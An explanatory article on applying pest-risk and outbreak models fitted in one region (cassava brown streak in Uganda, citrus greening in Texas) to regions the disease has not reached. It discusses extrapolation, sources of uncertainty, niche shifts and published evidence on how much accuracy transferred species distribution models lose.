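# Applying pest-risk and epidemic models to regions an outbreak has not reached: how uncertainty grows under new conditions

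## What does it mean to apply an outbreak model to a place the outbreak has not reached?

Cassava brown streak is a viral disease that rots the edible roots of cassava, the most important source of calories in sub-Saharan Africa after maize. Since 2004 it has spread more than 1,000 km from Uganda, south into Zambia and west into the centre of the Democratic Republic of Congo. It has not reached Nigeria, which lies farther west and grows more cassava than any other country. Plant-health officials there need to know when to expect it.

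Cassava brown streak disease has not reached Nigeria, so there are no Nigerian outbreak data to fit a model to. *Predicting the cross-continental spread of the cassava brown streak disease epidemic* (Godding, Stutt and colleagues, 2026) takes a model fitted to Ugandan surveys, supplies it with maps of cassava fields and of the whitefly that carries the viruses, and runs it across 32 countries. Using a model fitted in one place or period to predict another is called *model transfer*. Uganda is the *source region*, which provided the data for fitting, and Nigeria is one of the *target regions*. *Transferability* means how well the model predicts in the target region, measured on data from that region. Officials need a forecast for a disease-free country before anyone can make that measurement.

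Forecasters apply models to places an outbreak has not reached because the alternative is to wait for the disease to spread there and produce local data. *Modelling the spread and mitigation of an emerging vector-borne pathogen* (Nguyen, Bartels and Gilligan, 2023) examines citrus greening, a bacterial disease of citrus trees that insects spread. California did not have enough survey data to estimate how fast the disease moves there, so the paper uses estimates from Texas, adjusted for Californian orchards and weather.

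### The stages of an invasion

Plant-health assessors divide an invasion into entry, establishment, spread and impact. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) bases its method on these four steps, and *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (Jeger, Bragard and colleagues, 2018) sets out what an assessor should estimate at each.

| Stage | What happens | What the assessor estimates | Typical model |
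|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The pest arrives and reaches a host plant | Number of founding populations each route could start | Pathway model, which follows infested goods from origin to host |
| Establishment | A founding population survives for the foreseeable future | Number of founding populations that persist, given climate and hosts | Species distribution model |
| Spread | The pest occupies more ground | Added area, or added number of map units | Spread model |
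| Impact | The pest does damage | Change in yield, crop quality or biodiversity | Model of crop or ecosystem loss |

Ecologists divide the sequence slightly differently. *Invasion stages*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A species must overcome a barrier (geography, survival, reproduction or dispersal) to move from one stage to the next.

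The stage also depends on where one draws the border. When the cassava viruses cross from Cameroon into Nigeria, someone modelling all of Africa would count that as spread, while the Nigerian government would count it as entry. Someone could also bring the viruses in on infected cuttings by air or sea, a route the overland forecast leaves out.

Venette (2015) observed in *The challenge of modelling and mapping the future distribution and impact* that most published risk maps cover only one stage. Modellers use different tools and data for each stage. A district can be ideal for a pest that has no way of getting there, and Venette, Kriticos and colleagues (2010) warned in *Pest risk maps for invasive alien species* that officials may make significant errors if they misunderstand what a map shows.

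### Species distribution models

A *species distribution model* is a statistical model that links where people have recorded a species to the climate and other conditions at those sites. The cassava disease also has such a model, in *Current and future scenarios of suitability and expansion* (Sikazwe, Yocgo and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates the usual procedure.

They began with 750 records of the disease from published literature and from field surveys in East Africa. They attached data on temperature, rainfall, altitude, soil quality, and the area under cassava to each location, then dropped layers that largely duplicated others, leaving ten. Because the records show only where the disease is present, they scattered 1,000 random comparison points over the continent. They then fitted four algorithms to find the combinations of conditions that distinguish the recorded sites from the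 random ones. They applied each result to every grid cell in Africa and averaged the four to give each cell a suitability score between 0 and 1. About a third of Africa scored above 0.2, the bottom of their "low suitability" band, and parts of Nigeria scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which they classed as "suitable".

The map can mark southern Nigeria as a place where the disease would do well, but it cannot show when the disease would arrive, because the procedure does not model spread from one cell to the next.

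### Spread models

A *spread model* simulates how infection or infestation travels between places over time. In *Developing a predictive model for an emerging epidemic on cassava*, Godding, Stutt and colleagues (2023) built one for Uganda that was later reused in the continental forecast.

The model divides the country into cells of 1 km², each with a number of cassava fields and a relative abundance of whiteflies. Every field is either *susceptible* or *infected*. Many spread models add an *exposed* state for hosts that carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on; in the citrus model, a cell stays exposed for 15 months before it becomes infectious. The cassava model has no exposed state. It also has no recovery, because farmers replant with cuttings from the last crop, and the cuttings carry the virus into the new one.

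New infections appear in cell *i* at the rate

β × *w*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ × Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *I*ⱼ *K*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *S*ᵢ is the number of susceptible fields in cell *i*, *I*ⱼ is the number of infected fields in cell *j*, and *w* is the whitefly abundance in each cell. The *transmission rate* β sets the overall pace of spread. The *dispersal kernel* *K* gives how the chance of spread falls with the distance *d* between two cells. The cassava model uses a power law, *K*(*d*) = *A* *d*^−α, where *A* is a scaling constant and a smaller α means longer jumps on average. The citrus model uses an exponential kernel, which falls much faster at long distances.

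The computer draws the next infection at random according to these rates, updates the cell, recalculates the rates, and repeats. Each run produces one possible epidemic, so forecasters make thousands of runs. If the disease reaches a cell by 2040 in 15 out of every 100 runs, the forecast probability that it will reach that cell by then is 15%.

The values of α and β, which govern transmission, were estimated from field surveys in Uganda from 2004 to 2010. The team ran 233,600 simulations with different values, imitated the real surveys inside each one, and kept the 1,440 whose simulated survey results came close enough to the real ones. When the model is applied to Nigeria, it uses those 1,440 sets of Ugandan values with local maps of crops and whiteflies.

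### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Interpolation* is prediction for conditions that the fitting data cover, while *extrapolation* is prediction for conditions, or combinations of conditions, absent from those data. New combinations are easy to overlook. For example, if the records come only from hot, dry sites and cool, wet ones, predicting for a hot, wet site is extrapolation, even though the data include both heat and rain.

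That definition does not depend on distance, so it helps to distinguish *geographic extrapolation*, which is prediction outside the area the data came from, from *environmental extrapolation*, which is prediction outside the conditions the data came from. A distant place can have a climate similar to those in the data, in which case only geographic extrapolation applies.

The cassava disease is an example of the second, over a fairly modest distance. For more than 70 years it stayed near the East African coast, and according to earlier reports it could not survive above 1,000 m. From 2004 it broke out above that altitude in Uganda, which borders Kenya and Tanzania. Sikazwe and colleagues link the change to much larger whitefly populations in the highlands. A forecaster using coastal records would have had no data on what happens at altitude once whiteflies are abundant, and could easily have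 declared Uganda safe.

Nigeria is the less clear case. Sikazwe and colleagues had no disease records from West Africa, so every score there is a geographic extrapolation. In some cells it is also an environmental extrapolation, but the score alone doesn't show which cells those are. A cell may score 0.7 because its climate closely matches that of infected Ugandan districts, or because a fitted curve extends beyond the last data point and happens to be high there.

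### Four sources of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" covers several different troubles in a forecast like the cassava one, and they need different remedies.

*Chance variation* remains even if everything in the model is correct, and more data will not remove it. Each infection is a random draw, so two runs with identical settings produce different epidemics. In the continental simulations, Cameroon is the gateway to West Africa. Whether a few infections happen to pass through Cameroon by 2050 makes a large difference to the final size of the epidemic, because the disease multiplies quickly in Nigeria's dense cassava.

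*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers inside a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. Short jumps with a high transmission rate reproduce the Ugandan surveys about as well as long jumps with a low one, so the data are not enough to determine a single pair of values. Either pair gives roughly the right epidemic inside Uganda, but the choice matters much more over the distance to West Africa, because the runs that reach Nigeria by 2050 are mostly those with a low α, meaning long jumps.

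*Input error* is a fault in the model's input data. The whitefly map for the continent rests on 18,340 field records, 7,507 of them from Uganda and 227 from Gabon, and the modellers filled the gaps between survey points with a distance-weighted average. The disease records are also faulty. Surveyors look for symptoms on leaves, but root damage may show only at harvest, according to Down To Earth's *Deadly cassava virus threatens food security across Africa*. Godding and colleagues estimated that the Ugandan surveys missed about 15% of infected fields, and built that rate into their simulated surveys.

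*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model includes the right processes and links them correctly. Whiteflies carry the viruses over short distances. People carry them in cuttings, mostly from their own fields or from within 10 km, but occasionally from more than 50 km away. The model combines both in one kernel because nobody had the data to separate them. If Nigerian traders move cuttings differently from Ugandan traders, the kernel may have the wrong shape for Nigeria, and better Ugandan estimates of α will not correct it. The model also assumes that the map of cassava fields will stay the same until the 2050s, although nobody expects it to.

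The main forecast accounts for only two of the four sources of uncertainty. Godding and colleagues report that the disease reaches Nigeria by 2040 in about 15% of simulations and by 2050 in 45%. The results vary between runs because of chance and the uncertain parameters. Every run uses the same whitefly map and the same single kernel, so the spread of the results does not reflect possible errors in either, however many runs are made.

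### AUC, calibration and credible intervals

The usual score for a species distribution model is the *AUC* (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen site where the species occurs above a randomly chosen comparison site. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sikazwe and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.995 for the cassava disease.

The score is weaker evidence about Nigeria than it looks, because it measures interpolation within the surveyed countries and the test included no West African records. The models were fitted to a random 80% of the records and tested on the other 20%. Surveyors had collected many of these records at intervals of 7 to 20 km along roads, so a test record will often have a near neighbour among the fitting records. The comparison points fell anywhere in Africa, including deserts, which are easy to rank below a Ugandan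 cassava field.

AUC also depends only on the order of the suitability scores, so halving every score on the map would not change it. It therefore does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 15% chance, they happen about 15% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single arrival date in Nigeria cannot show whether the 15% was right. Suitability scores are not probabilities in this sense, because their level depends partly on how many random comparison points the modeller chose to add.

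Spread models usually come with *credible intervals*. In Bayesian fitting, the forecaster starts with a range of possible values for a parameter and reweights them by how well each explains the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the resulting probability. EFSA asks assessors in its guidance to report a median and a 95% range, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the transmission rate for citrus greening in Texas at 0.33 a day, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.41, and the distance scale of the kernel, α, at 1.96 km, with an interval of 1.61 to 2.48. Because the kernel is exponential, proportional to e^(−*r*/α) at distance *r*, even this apparently narrow interval for α leaves wide uncertainty at long range. At 10 km the kernel has fallen to 0.2% of its starting value if α is 1.61 km and to 1.8% if α is 2.48 km, a ninefold difference. At 20 km the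 difference is nearly eightyfold. The interval is also conditional on both the exponential form and the Texan data. It stays the same width when the model is applied to California, although no Californian observations were used to estimate it.

### Who uses the predictions

Governments are the main users of these models' results. EFSA writes its assessments for the plant-health authorities of the European Union and its member states, who decide which pests to regulate and what requirements imported plants must meet. The assessors run the model with and without a proposed measure, and the officials compare the two results. Risk maps also inform decisions about international trade restrictions, domestic quarantines and the design of pest surveys, according to Venette and colleagues.

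A country can also use an expected arrival date to work out how long it has to build up supplies, which for cassava means virus-free cuttings. Between 2013 and 2015, projects in Uganda distributed about 40 million of them, which reduced the disease around Kampala until the programme stopped. Growing that many cuttings takes time, so a country that expects the disease in 2030 needs a different budget now from one that expects it in 2050.

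Outbreak models can help choose which fields to survey. Nigeria inspects about 600 cassava fields a year, spread evenly over the country. Ferris, Stutt and colleagues (2024), in *Computational models for improving surveillance for the early detection of direct introduction*, simulated 100 epidemics in Nigeria, each from a different random starting point, and tested other ways of choosing the fields. The best plan put more inspections where cassava is dense and stopped inspecting a state once inspectors had found the disease there. In Plateau, a state with little cassava, this plan found the disease as quickly with 100 fields a year nationwide as the next best plan did with 1,000.

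The simulated epidemics behind that result used Nigerian maps but the Ugandan transmission rate and kernel. If the real rate in Nigeria is different, all the detection delays will shift, though the same plan may still rank first. A wrong kernel is a bigger problem, because it could change which states the disease reaches early, and therefore where the inspectors should be.

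## Why does a model that fits well in one region fail in another?

The Ugandan cassava model reproduces the Ugandan surveys reasonably well. If it turns out to be wrong about Nigeria, something must differ between the two countries, and whether more Ugandan data would have helped depends on what differs.

Write *x* for the conditions at a site (temperature, rainfall, whitefly numbers and so on) and *y* for whether the pest lives there. A species distribution model tries to estimate P(*y*|*x*), the chance of finding the pest given the conditions. In a spread model, the transmission rate and the dispersal kernel do a similar job, because they turn a map of conditions into a pattern of infection. Two things can change when the model moves:

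- *Covariate shift*: the target region has a different mix of conditions, so P(*x*) changes, but the pest responds to any given condition as it did before, so P(*y*|*x*) stays the same.
- *Relationship shift*: P(*y*|*x*) itself changes. For example, both regions have sites with 22 °C and 900 mm of rain, but the pest occupies 60% of them in one region and 10% in the other.

Covariate shift harms a forecast because surveys measure the response only under the conditions at the surveyed sites. It would do no harm if the forecaster knew the true P(*y*|*x*) for every *x*. More source data can therefore help if they come from places with conditions like those in the target region. If only 3% of the Ugandan survey sites were as hot and wet as southern Nigeria, extra surveys in Uganda's hottest, wettest districts would improve the Nigerian forecast, while extra surveys in the cool highlands would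 do little for it. If Uganda had no districts that hot and wet, more surveys there could not provide the missing data.

More data from the region where a model was fitted cannot reveal a relationship shift, a change in how the disease responds to conditions. For example, a disease surveyed in Uganda might respond to conditions the same way in Nigeria, or it might spread half as readily there under the same conditions. The Ugandan surveys would be identical in both cases, so the forecaster needs observations from Nigeria, or independent knowledge of the biology, to tell which is true.

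### Conditions missing from the source data

Suppose surveyors have recorded a pest at sites between 5 and 20 °C, and the warmer the site, the more often they found it. The target region is at 26 °C. Here are three curves for the chance of finding the pest:

| Shape of the curve | 5 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 26 °C (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
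| Plateau above 20 °C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hump with its peak at 20 °C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The curves are identical from 5 to 20 °C, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. At 26 °C their predictions range from two sites in three to one in fifty. Ecologists call this a *truncated response curve* because the data cover only part of the curve.

The choice of algorithm often determines what a model predicts at temperatures higher than those in the survey data. A regression with a straight-line term keeps rising, while a method built from decision trees stays at the last value it reached. Neither behaviour is based on the insect's biology. The true curve must eventually fall, because every insect has a temperature that kills it, but the survey data don't show where the peak is.

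Some ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond the data by more than a tenth of the sampled range, which here would mean stopping at 21.5 °C. Yates, Bouchet and colleagues (2018), in *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models*, doubt that this rule gives users much practical guidance. Their review, by 50 specialists, also found that the success of published transfers had little to do with distance in kilometres and depended far more on how dissimilar the conditions were.

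A model can also fail in a new region if its predictors rise and fall together in the source region, because the data can't show how much each one matters. If every extra degree there comes with an extra 100 mm of rain, and each such step raises the chance of finding the pest by 4 percentage points, the data fit a pest that responds only to warmth, only to rain, or to any mixture of the two whose effects add up to 4 points. In a target region that is 5 degrees warmer but no wetter, the warmth-only model predicts a rise of 20 points and the rain-only model predicts no change. The models can disagree this much even when the target's temperature and rainfall are each well within the range of the source data, because their combination is new.

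Modellers often drop one of two correlated predictors, as Sikazwe and colleagues did for cassava. That makes the fit more stable, but the predictor they keep then represents the effects of both.

If Sikazwe and colleagues are right about the highland whiteflies, the old belief that cassava brown streak could not survive above 1,000 m was a mistake of this kind, because a shortage of whiteflies, rather than the altitude itself, limited the disease there.

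### A different response to the same conditions

Relationship shifts often come from something the model leaves out. Let *z* be the presence of a competitor that nobody recorded. The response that the model picks up is then an average over sites with and without it:

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *z*) P(*z*|*x*), summed over the values of *z*

Suppose that at a given temperature a pest occupies 80% of sites without a competitor and 20% of sites with it. If the competitor lives at three quarters of the source sites, the pest occupies 35% of them overall (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%). A model fitted to those sites using only temperature would predict 35% for a target region at the same temperature. If the competitor is absent there, the pest would occupy 80%, so the prediction would be 45 percentage points too low even though the pest itself has not changed. The same arithmetic applies to a missing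 predator, or to an extra host plant that keeps the pest alive between crops.

If the forecaster adds the competitor to the model, the difference between the regions becomes a covariate shift, and source data can help again, provided some source sites lack the competitor. Whether a difference counts as a covariate shift therefore depends partly on which variables the forecaster had the data to include.

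Ecologists distinguish between a species' *fundamental niche*, the full set of conditions it could live in, and its *realised niche*, the part it occupies given its enemies, its competitors and the barriers around it. Distribution models use records from the realised niche. *Modeling the Historical and Future Potential Global Distribution of the Pepper Weevil*, on an insect pest of pepper crops, lists this reliance among its limitations.

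The prickly pear cactus *Opuntia ficus-indica*, which has a small native range in Mesoamerica, shows how much the two niches can differ. Rönnfeldt, Holle and colleagues (2026), in *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history and biogeographic context*, found that it had moved into comparatively many new climates in all eight regions they studied. Plants with small native ranges generally expanded into new climates more than other plants did, which suggests that something other than climate had limited their native ranges.

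Adaptation after introduction is harder to deal with, because the organism's response changes even when conditions are the same. Spotted knapweed, a Eurasian plant that invaded North America, is the usual example. More than half of its invaded distribution lies outside its native climatic niche, according to Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues (2012), in *Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders*. They mention hybridisation and weaker competition from its new neighbours as possible causes, but the distribution data cannot separate the two. Several other plants in their sample had also mixed genetically or escaped their natural enemies, without any major move into new climates. Rönnfeldt and colleagues expected short-lived plants to expand more, because they have more generations in which to adapt, but found no consistent pattern. Rapid adaptation can make a forecast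 fail, but I would not assume it is the usual reason.

Control measures affect how fast the disease spreads, too. Virus-free cuttings reduced the disease around Kampala while the Ugandan programme lasted. A transmission rate estimated from surveys in those years would be too low for a country with no such programme, even one with the same climate, crops and whiteflies.

### Records that misstate where the pest can live

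A model can also fail because the records give a distorted picture of the source region, the target region or both.

An invading species has not had time to reach every place that would suit it, so its absence from a site is weak evidence that the site is unsuitable. Rönnfeldt and colleagues compared the climates castor bean occupies in its native range with those it occupies elsewhere. Some 200 years after its introduction to North America, it was absent from only 1.6% of the climate space shared by the two ranges. It reached the Pacific Islands three years before North America but is still absent from 43.4% of the shared climate space there, probably because the sea keeps it from moving between islands. A model fitted to the Pacific records would treat many suitable climates as unsuitable.

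The cassava suitability map has a version of this problem, because some of its random comparison points presumably fell in West Africa, where the disease has never had the chance to establish. Each of those points lowers the score for West African conditions.

Recording effort is uneven as well. What a database contains is roughly

P(recorded|*x*) = P(present|*x*) × P(surveyed|*x*) × P(detected|present, surveyed, *x*)

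Suppose a pest is equally common in lowlands and highlands, but surveyors visit the lowlands six times as often because the roads and survey money are there. The database will hold six lowland records for every highland one, and a model that doesn't correct for survey effort will wrongly show that the pest prefers low ground. Adding more records from the same roads will make this false preference look more certain.

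Missed infections can make a correct forecast look wrong. The Ugandan surveys missed about 15% of infected fields, so they would record a true infection rate of 20% as 17%. If inspectors elsewhere missed half of the infected fields, they would record the same true rate as 10%, and the disease would seem to behave differently there.

### How much niche change matters to a transferred model

*Niche conservatism* is the assumption that a species occupies the same conditions wherever it lives. Ecologists can test it using biological invasions, because an invasive species has separate records from its native and introduced ranges. Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasions reveal how niche change affects the transferability of species distribution models*, gathered results on 217 invasive species from 50 published studies. In each case, researchers had fitted a model to the native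 range and tested it on the introduced range.

The studies used different accuracy scores, so the team converted them all to a scale from 0 (every site wrong) to 10 (every site right). They then measured niche change in two ways. One was the verdict of the original studies, which had called the niche either "conserved" or "shifted". The other divides the climates that a species occupies into three parts:

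- *Stability*: climates it occupies in both ranges.
- *Expansion*: climates it occupies only in the introduced range.
- *Unfilling*: climates it occupies only in the native range.

This second measure uses only studies that compared climates available in both ranges. That restriction removes most of the covariate shift, so expansion measures relationship shift almost directly. Unfilling is more ambiguous because it often means the species is still spreading.

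Models did worse for species with a shifted niche (estimated effect −0.54, 80% credible interval −0.87 to −0.21). On the three-part measure, transferability rose with stability (1.29, interval 0.81 to 1.77) and fell with unfilling (−0.81, interval −1.25 to −0.37). The estimate for expansion was also negative (−0.76), but its interval included zero (−1.54 to 0.02). Few species in the data had expanded much, so that effect is hard to estimate.

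The number of native records mattered more than any of these. On a common scale, its effect was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for stability in the same analysis. More records give a better estimate of the response and make it harder for a model to fit noise. But part of the effect may arise because species with many records also tend to be widespread and well studied. Similarly, models with more predictors appeared to transfer better, but Liu and colleagues suspect an artefact, because nearly all the models with nine predictors were for birds and mammals, whose models tend to transfer well anyway. They also had no information on competitors or predators for any of the 50 studies.

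The newer study *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* helps to separate the effects of expansion and unfilling. Expansion lowered several accuracy scores, including *sensitivity*, the share of occupied sites that the model classifies as suitable. This is expected because an expanding species lives in places the native model classifies as unsuitable. Unfilling had no significant effect on AUC and was associated with higher sensitivity. A species that occupies only part of its native niche rarely lives in places the model classifies as unsuitable.

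*Data for improving SDM transferability of global freshwater invaders with non-conservative niches* (2026) compares how much extra data improved model transfer for three invasive freshwater mussels. Zebra mussels kept a stable niche as they invaded, while golden and quagga mussels expanded into new climates and left old ones unfilled. Adding records from the invaded range and a wider set of environmental variables improved the predictions for zebra mussels but helped the other two less.

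The mussel study also proposes minimum values for an accurate prediction, including 0.9 on the Boyce index and 0.2 on Schoener's *D*. The Boyce index runs from −1 to 1 and is high when records concentrate where the model gives high scores. Schoener's *D* measures overlap from 0 to 1. Three species are a weak basis for general thresholds. The zebra mussel result is consistent with an earlier success, though. Yates and colleagues report that transferred models predicted the mussel's establishment in the North American Great Lakes five years before anyone found it there.

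### Do species keep their climatic niche?

Many ecologists think large niche changes are unusual. Petitpierre and colleagues compared 50 plants across Eurasia, North America and Australia. Between Eurasia and North America, only 14% of the species had more than 10% of their invaded distribution outside their native niche. In *Most invasive species largely conserve their climatic niche* (2020), Liu, Wolter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for 434 species. Most of the 86 studies they drew on had rejected niche conservatism, but the team found very little niche expansion when they analysed the reported changes in a consistent way.

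By contrast, Atwater, Ervine and Barney (2017), in *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants*, detected climatic niche shifts in 65% to 100% of 815 plant species, depending on how they measured the shifts.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a shift. Petitpierre and colleagues count a move into climates that the species could have occupied at home but did not. They exclude unfilling, which exceeded 10% in 48% of their species, because they attribute it mostly to unfinished spread. Had they included it, they would have reported far more shifts. The shifts that Atwater and colleagues found tended to follow differences in the climates available on each continent, which is closer to covariate shift than to a change in the plant.

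A single data set can support both answers. Rönnfeldt and colleagues examined 1,566 introductions of 316 plants. The median expansion was 0.78% and the median unfilling 17.6%, which appears to strongly support conservatism, but only 45.5% of introductions passed a test of whether the native and introduced niches were more alike than chance would produce. No species had niches significantly less alike than chance. Unfilling also shrank the longer a plant had been in a region, so many of the failures on the similarity test may be temporary.

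Low expansion suggests that relationship shift is less of a concern for forecasters, at least for plants and in climates that both regions share. It doesn't rule out truncated response curves, because these comparisons leave out the climates that only one region has. The garden plant *Impatiens walleriana*, native to East Africa, seems to have moved into wetter and cooler climates abroad. Mandle and colleagues (2010), in *Conclusions about Niche Expansion in Introduced Impatiens walleriana Populations Depend on Method of Analysis*, found that the apparent expansion disappeared once they allowed for the climates available in each region. The plant may always have tolerated such places but had none to grow in at home, so a model fitted to its East African records could still fail to identify them as suitable.

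A plant that expands only slightly into a new climate may also occupy a large area that the map marked as safe. Rönnfeldt and colleagues point out that this can happen when the new climate is common in the target region.

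## How much accuracy is lost when distribution models are moved?

Most species largely keep to their old climates, but a plant-health official cannot infer from this how often a transferred map is right. Ecologists can measure that accuracy directly with invasive species by fitting a model to the native range and comparing its predictions for the invaded range with records from that range.

The two ranges are geographically separate, so this test is harder than holding back a random share of records from one region, as Sikazwe and colleagues did for cassava. A random test gives very high accuracy that applies only to a limited area, according to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026). Invasions are also common enough for ecologists to repeat the harder test hundreds of times.

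### The average loss

In *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020) collected 65 studies that had tested how well models transfer, covering 235 species. They converted every score to a 0–10 scale, so an AUC of 0.8 becomes 8 and an AUC of 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, becomes 5. The models averaged 9.39 in the native range, which the team labels "excellent", and 6.64 in the introduced range, which it labels "poor".

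Models fitted in the introduced range did about as badly in the native range as models moved the other way, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from moving the models, not from something peculiar to newly invaded places. The researchers also found no sign that transferability had improved over 14 years of studies.

A synthesis like this combines models that 65 research teams built in different ways. Nguyen and Leung (2022), in *How well do species distribution models predict occurrences in exotic ranges?*, avoided that problem by building every model with one procedure. They fitted models for 647 land species, 591 of them plants, and transferred the models to 1,867 invaded ranges. Every model used the same eight measures of climate, terrain and vegetation. They ran the whole analysis twice, once with a *generalised additive model* (GAM), a regression that allows curved responses to each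 measure, and once with MaxEnt, a popular machine-learning method for data that record only where a species is present.

| | Species | Mean score in native range | Mean score after transfer | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 0–10 scale | 235 | 9.39 | 6.64 | 63% |
| Nguyen and Leung, GAM, AUC | 647 | 0.811 | 0.699 | 36% |
| Nguyen and Leung, MaxEnt, AUC | 647 | 0.827 | 0.692 | 41% |

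The last column gives the share of a model's margin over guessing that is lost after transfer. MaxEnt models, for example, score on average 0.327 above guessing in the native range and 0.192 above it elsewhere.

Individual transfers varied widely around the averages. Nguyen and Leung treat an AUC of 0.7 as the minimum for a useful model, and 52.5% of the GAM transfers and 54.7% of the MaxEnt transfers fell below it. But roughly a quarter of the GAM transfers and a fifth of the MaxEnt transfers scored above 0.8, about as well as a typical model does in its native range.

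A good score in the native range is only a weak sign that a model will transfer well. In the 2020 synthesis, each extra point in the native-range score was associated with about a third of a point more after transfer (0.34, 95% credible interval 0.05 to 0.63). In the 2022 study, MaxEnt scored slightly higher than the other algorithm in the native range but slightly lower after transfer, so a forecaster who chose by native-range score would have picked the slightly worse one.

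### Why the two studies disagree about the size of the fall

The two studies differ less on the accuracy of transferred models (roughly 0.66 and 0.70 in AUC terms) than on the accuracy of models in their native range (0.94 and 0.82). Much of their disagreement about lost accuracy therefore comes from the native-range scores, which depend heavily on the comparison points.

AUC rises when the comparison sites are easy to rule out, as deserts probably were for the cassava model. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for species distribution models, scores each species only within its native range, because scoring over the whole globe would count huge areas that the species cannot occupy as correct predictions of absence. In the 2020 synthesis, 199 of the 441 transferred models took their comparison points from an unconstrained area, so some of those high scores may be inflated.

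Nguyen and Leung chose harder comparison points to deal with uneven recording. For each species, they used places in the same range where people had recorded other members of its taxonomic class. If botanists mostly look for plants near roads, both the occupied sites and the comparison sites will be near roads, so learning where the roads are doesn't help a model tell them apart.

The paper argues that most older studies did not correct for uneven recording. People record species near roads and towns on every continent, so a model that had partly learned the habits of recorders would appear to transfer well. If so, the true figure for the older models is lower than 6.64. This is plausible, but the paper does not rerun any of those models to check it.

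### Which transfers go better

The studies' findings conflict on which groups of species have the most transferable models. Liu and colleagues found the highest transferability for birds and mammals (7.33) and the lowest for aquatic species (4.79, slightly worse than guessing). In the 2022 study, mammals and birds were among the weakest groups, with mean AUCs of about 0.65 and 0.67, while plants averaged 0.70.

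Both teams offer an explanation for their result. The 2020 paper suggests that broad climate, the only kind of predictor in most of these models, limits birds and mammals more than it limits other groups. Smaller organisms also have shorter generations and may adapt faster. Nguyen and Leung suggest that sightings of mobile animals are less reliable evidence of where they live.

Neither sample is strong enough to settle how the groups rank. The 2022 study scored only 26 transfers for mammals and 49 for birds, and the 2020 synthesis had more models but far less control over their quality. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals*, a 2026 study of 194 species, calls transferability "generally good". This offers little support for the 2020 ranking, because the study compares mammals with no other group and each team sets its own thresholds for "good" and "poor". The low aquatic score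 comes from only 52 models in nine studies, and the 2022 study left out aquatic species.

The two studies agree more about where transfers do well or badly. Transfers to Australia did comparatively well in the synthesis (7.87), as did transfers to Oceania in the 2022 study (AUC about 0.72). Transfers to Europe did badly in both, which is surprising because the continent has so many naturalists. In the synthesis, they scored 4.87 for species from Asia and 5.59 for species from North America. Nguyen and Leung wonder whether centuries of farming and building have weakened the link between European wildlife and climate.

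The accuracy of a single model for a single species can vary widely between target regions. *Global Potential Distribution and Climatic Niche Dynamics of the Invasive Alien Weed* fitted a model to North American records of *Solanum rostratum* and applied it to four invaded regions. On the Boyce index, where 1 is the best score and 0 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.82 in Russia and Eastern Europe, 0.62 in Western Europe, 0.17 in China and 0.06 in Australia. The Australian score is based on only 31 records, and the paper describes it as unstable. The paper attributes the low score in China to a biological change in the weed, but the weed may always have been able to tolerate the conditions there, and the same kind of explanation may apply to *Impatiens walleriana*.

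In the 2022 study, models were clearly less accurate when transferred to islands. If the paper's estimates are converted back into AUC and other factors are held constant, a model with an AUC of 0.70 on a mainland would drop to about 0.64 or 0.65 on an island. Distance had a much smaller effect. Moving one standard deviation farther from the native range would lower the same model's AUC from 0.70 to about 0.69. Yates and colleagues had reported that distance mattered little in published transfers, and an effect this small would be easy to miss in a smaller sample.

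Recent invaders were easier to predict than older ones in both the synthesis and the MaxEnt half of the 2022 study. Both teams had reason to expect the opposite, because a species that is still spreading has not yet reached many suitable places. Nguyen and Leung suggest that an invader settles in the best habitat first and moves into poorer places later. If so, a transferred map may predict the first decades of an invasion better than its final extent.

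Liu and colleagues found that neither MaxEnt nor ensembles, which average several algorithms, improved transfer. Models with more predictors transferred worse, presumably because a complicated model can fit patterns that exist only in the source region. The group's 2022 synthesis on niche change found the opposite effect for predictors, but they suspected an artefact, so the earlier result is probably more reliable. More native records helped in both of the group's syntheses, but in Nguyen and Leung's study, GAMs with more native records did slightly worse. Nguyen and Leung could not explain this result and think it may be due to chance.

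All 14 factors in Nguyen and Leung's study together explained only 24% of the variation in transferability for GAMs and 18% for MaxEnt. Predictions are likely to be more accurate for a recent invader in North America (mean AUC near 0.8) than for an island in Asia (near 0.6), but the accuracy of any particular map is mostly unknown until it can be checked against new records.

### Only successful invaders can be scored

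Neither study found that new conditions had a clear effect on accuracy, although one would expect models to do worse where conditions differ more from those in the native range. Liu and colleagues compared models transferred only within climates found in both the native and invaded ranges with models transferred more freely. Nguyen and Leung measured the share of sites in each invaded range with conditions outside those of the native range, and estimated an effect of almost exactly zero.

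These data are too limited to show that environmental extrapolation is harmless or that the trouble with truncated response curves is mostly theoretical. On average, only about 12% of sites (GAM) or 13% (MaxEnt) in the 2022 study had conditions outside the native range. As Nguyen and Leung acknowledge, that is too few to show what happens in unfamiliar environments. Their measure also checks one variable at a time, so it can miss new combinations of familiar values. The 2020 synthesis recorded extrapolation only as yes or no, based on what the original studies reported.

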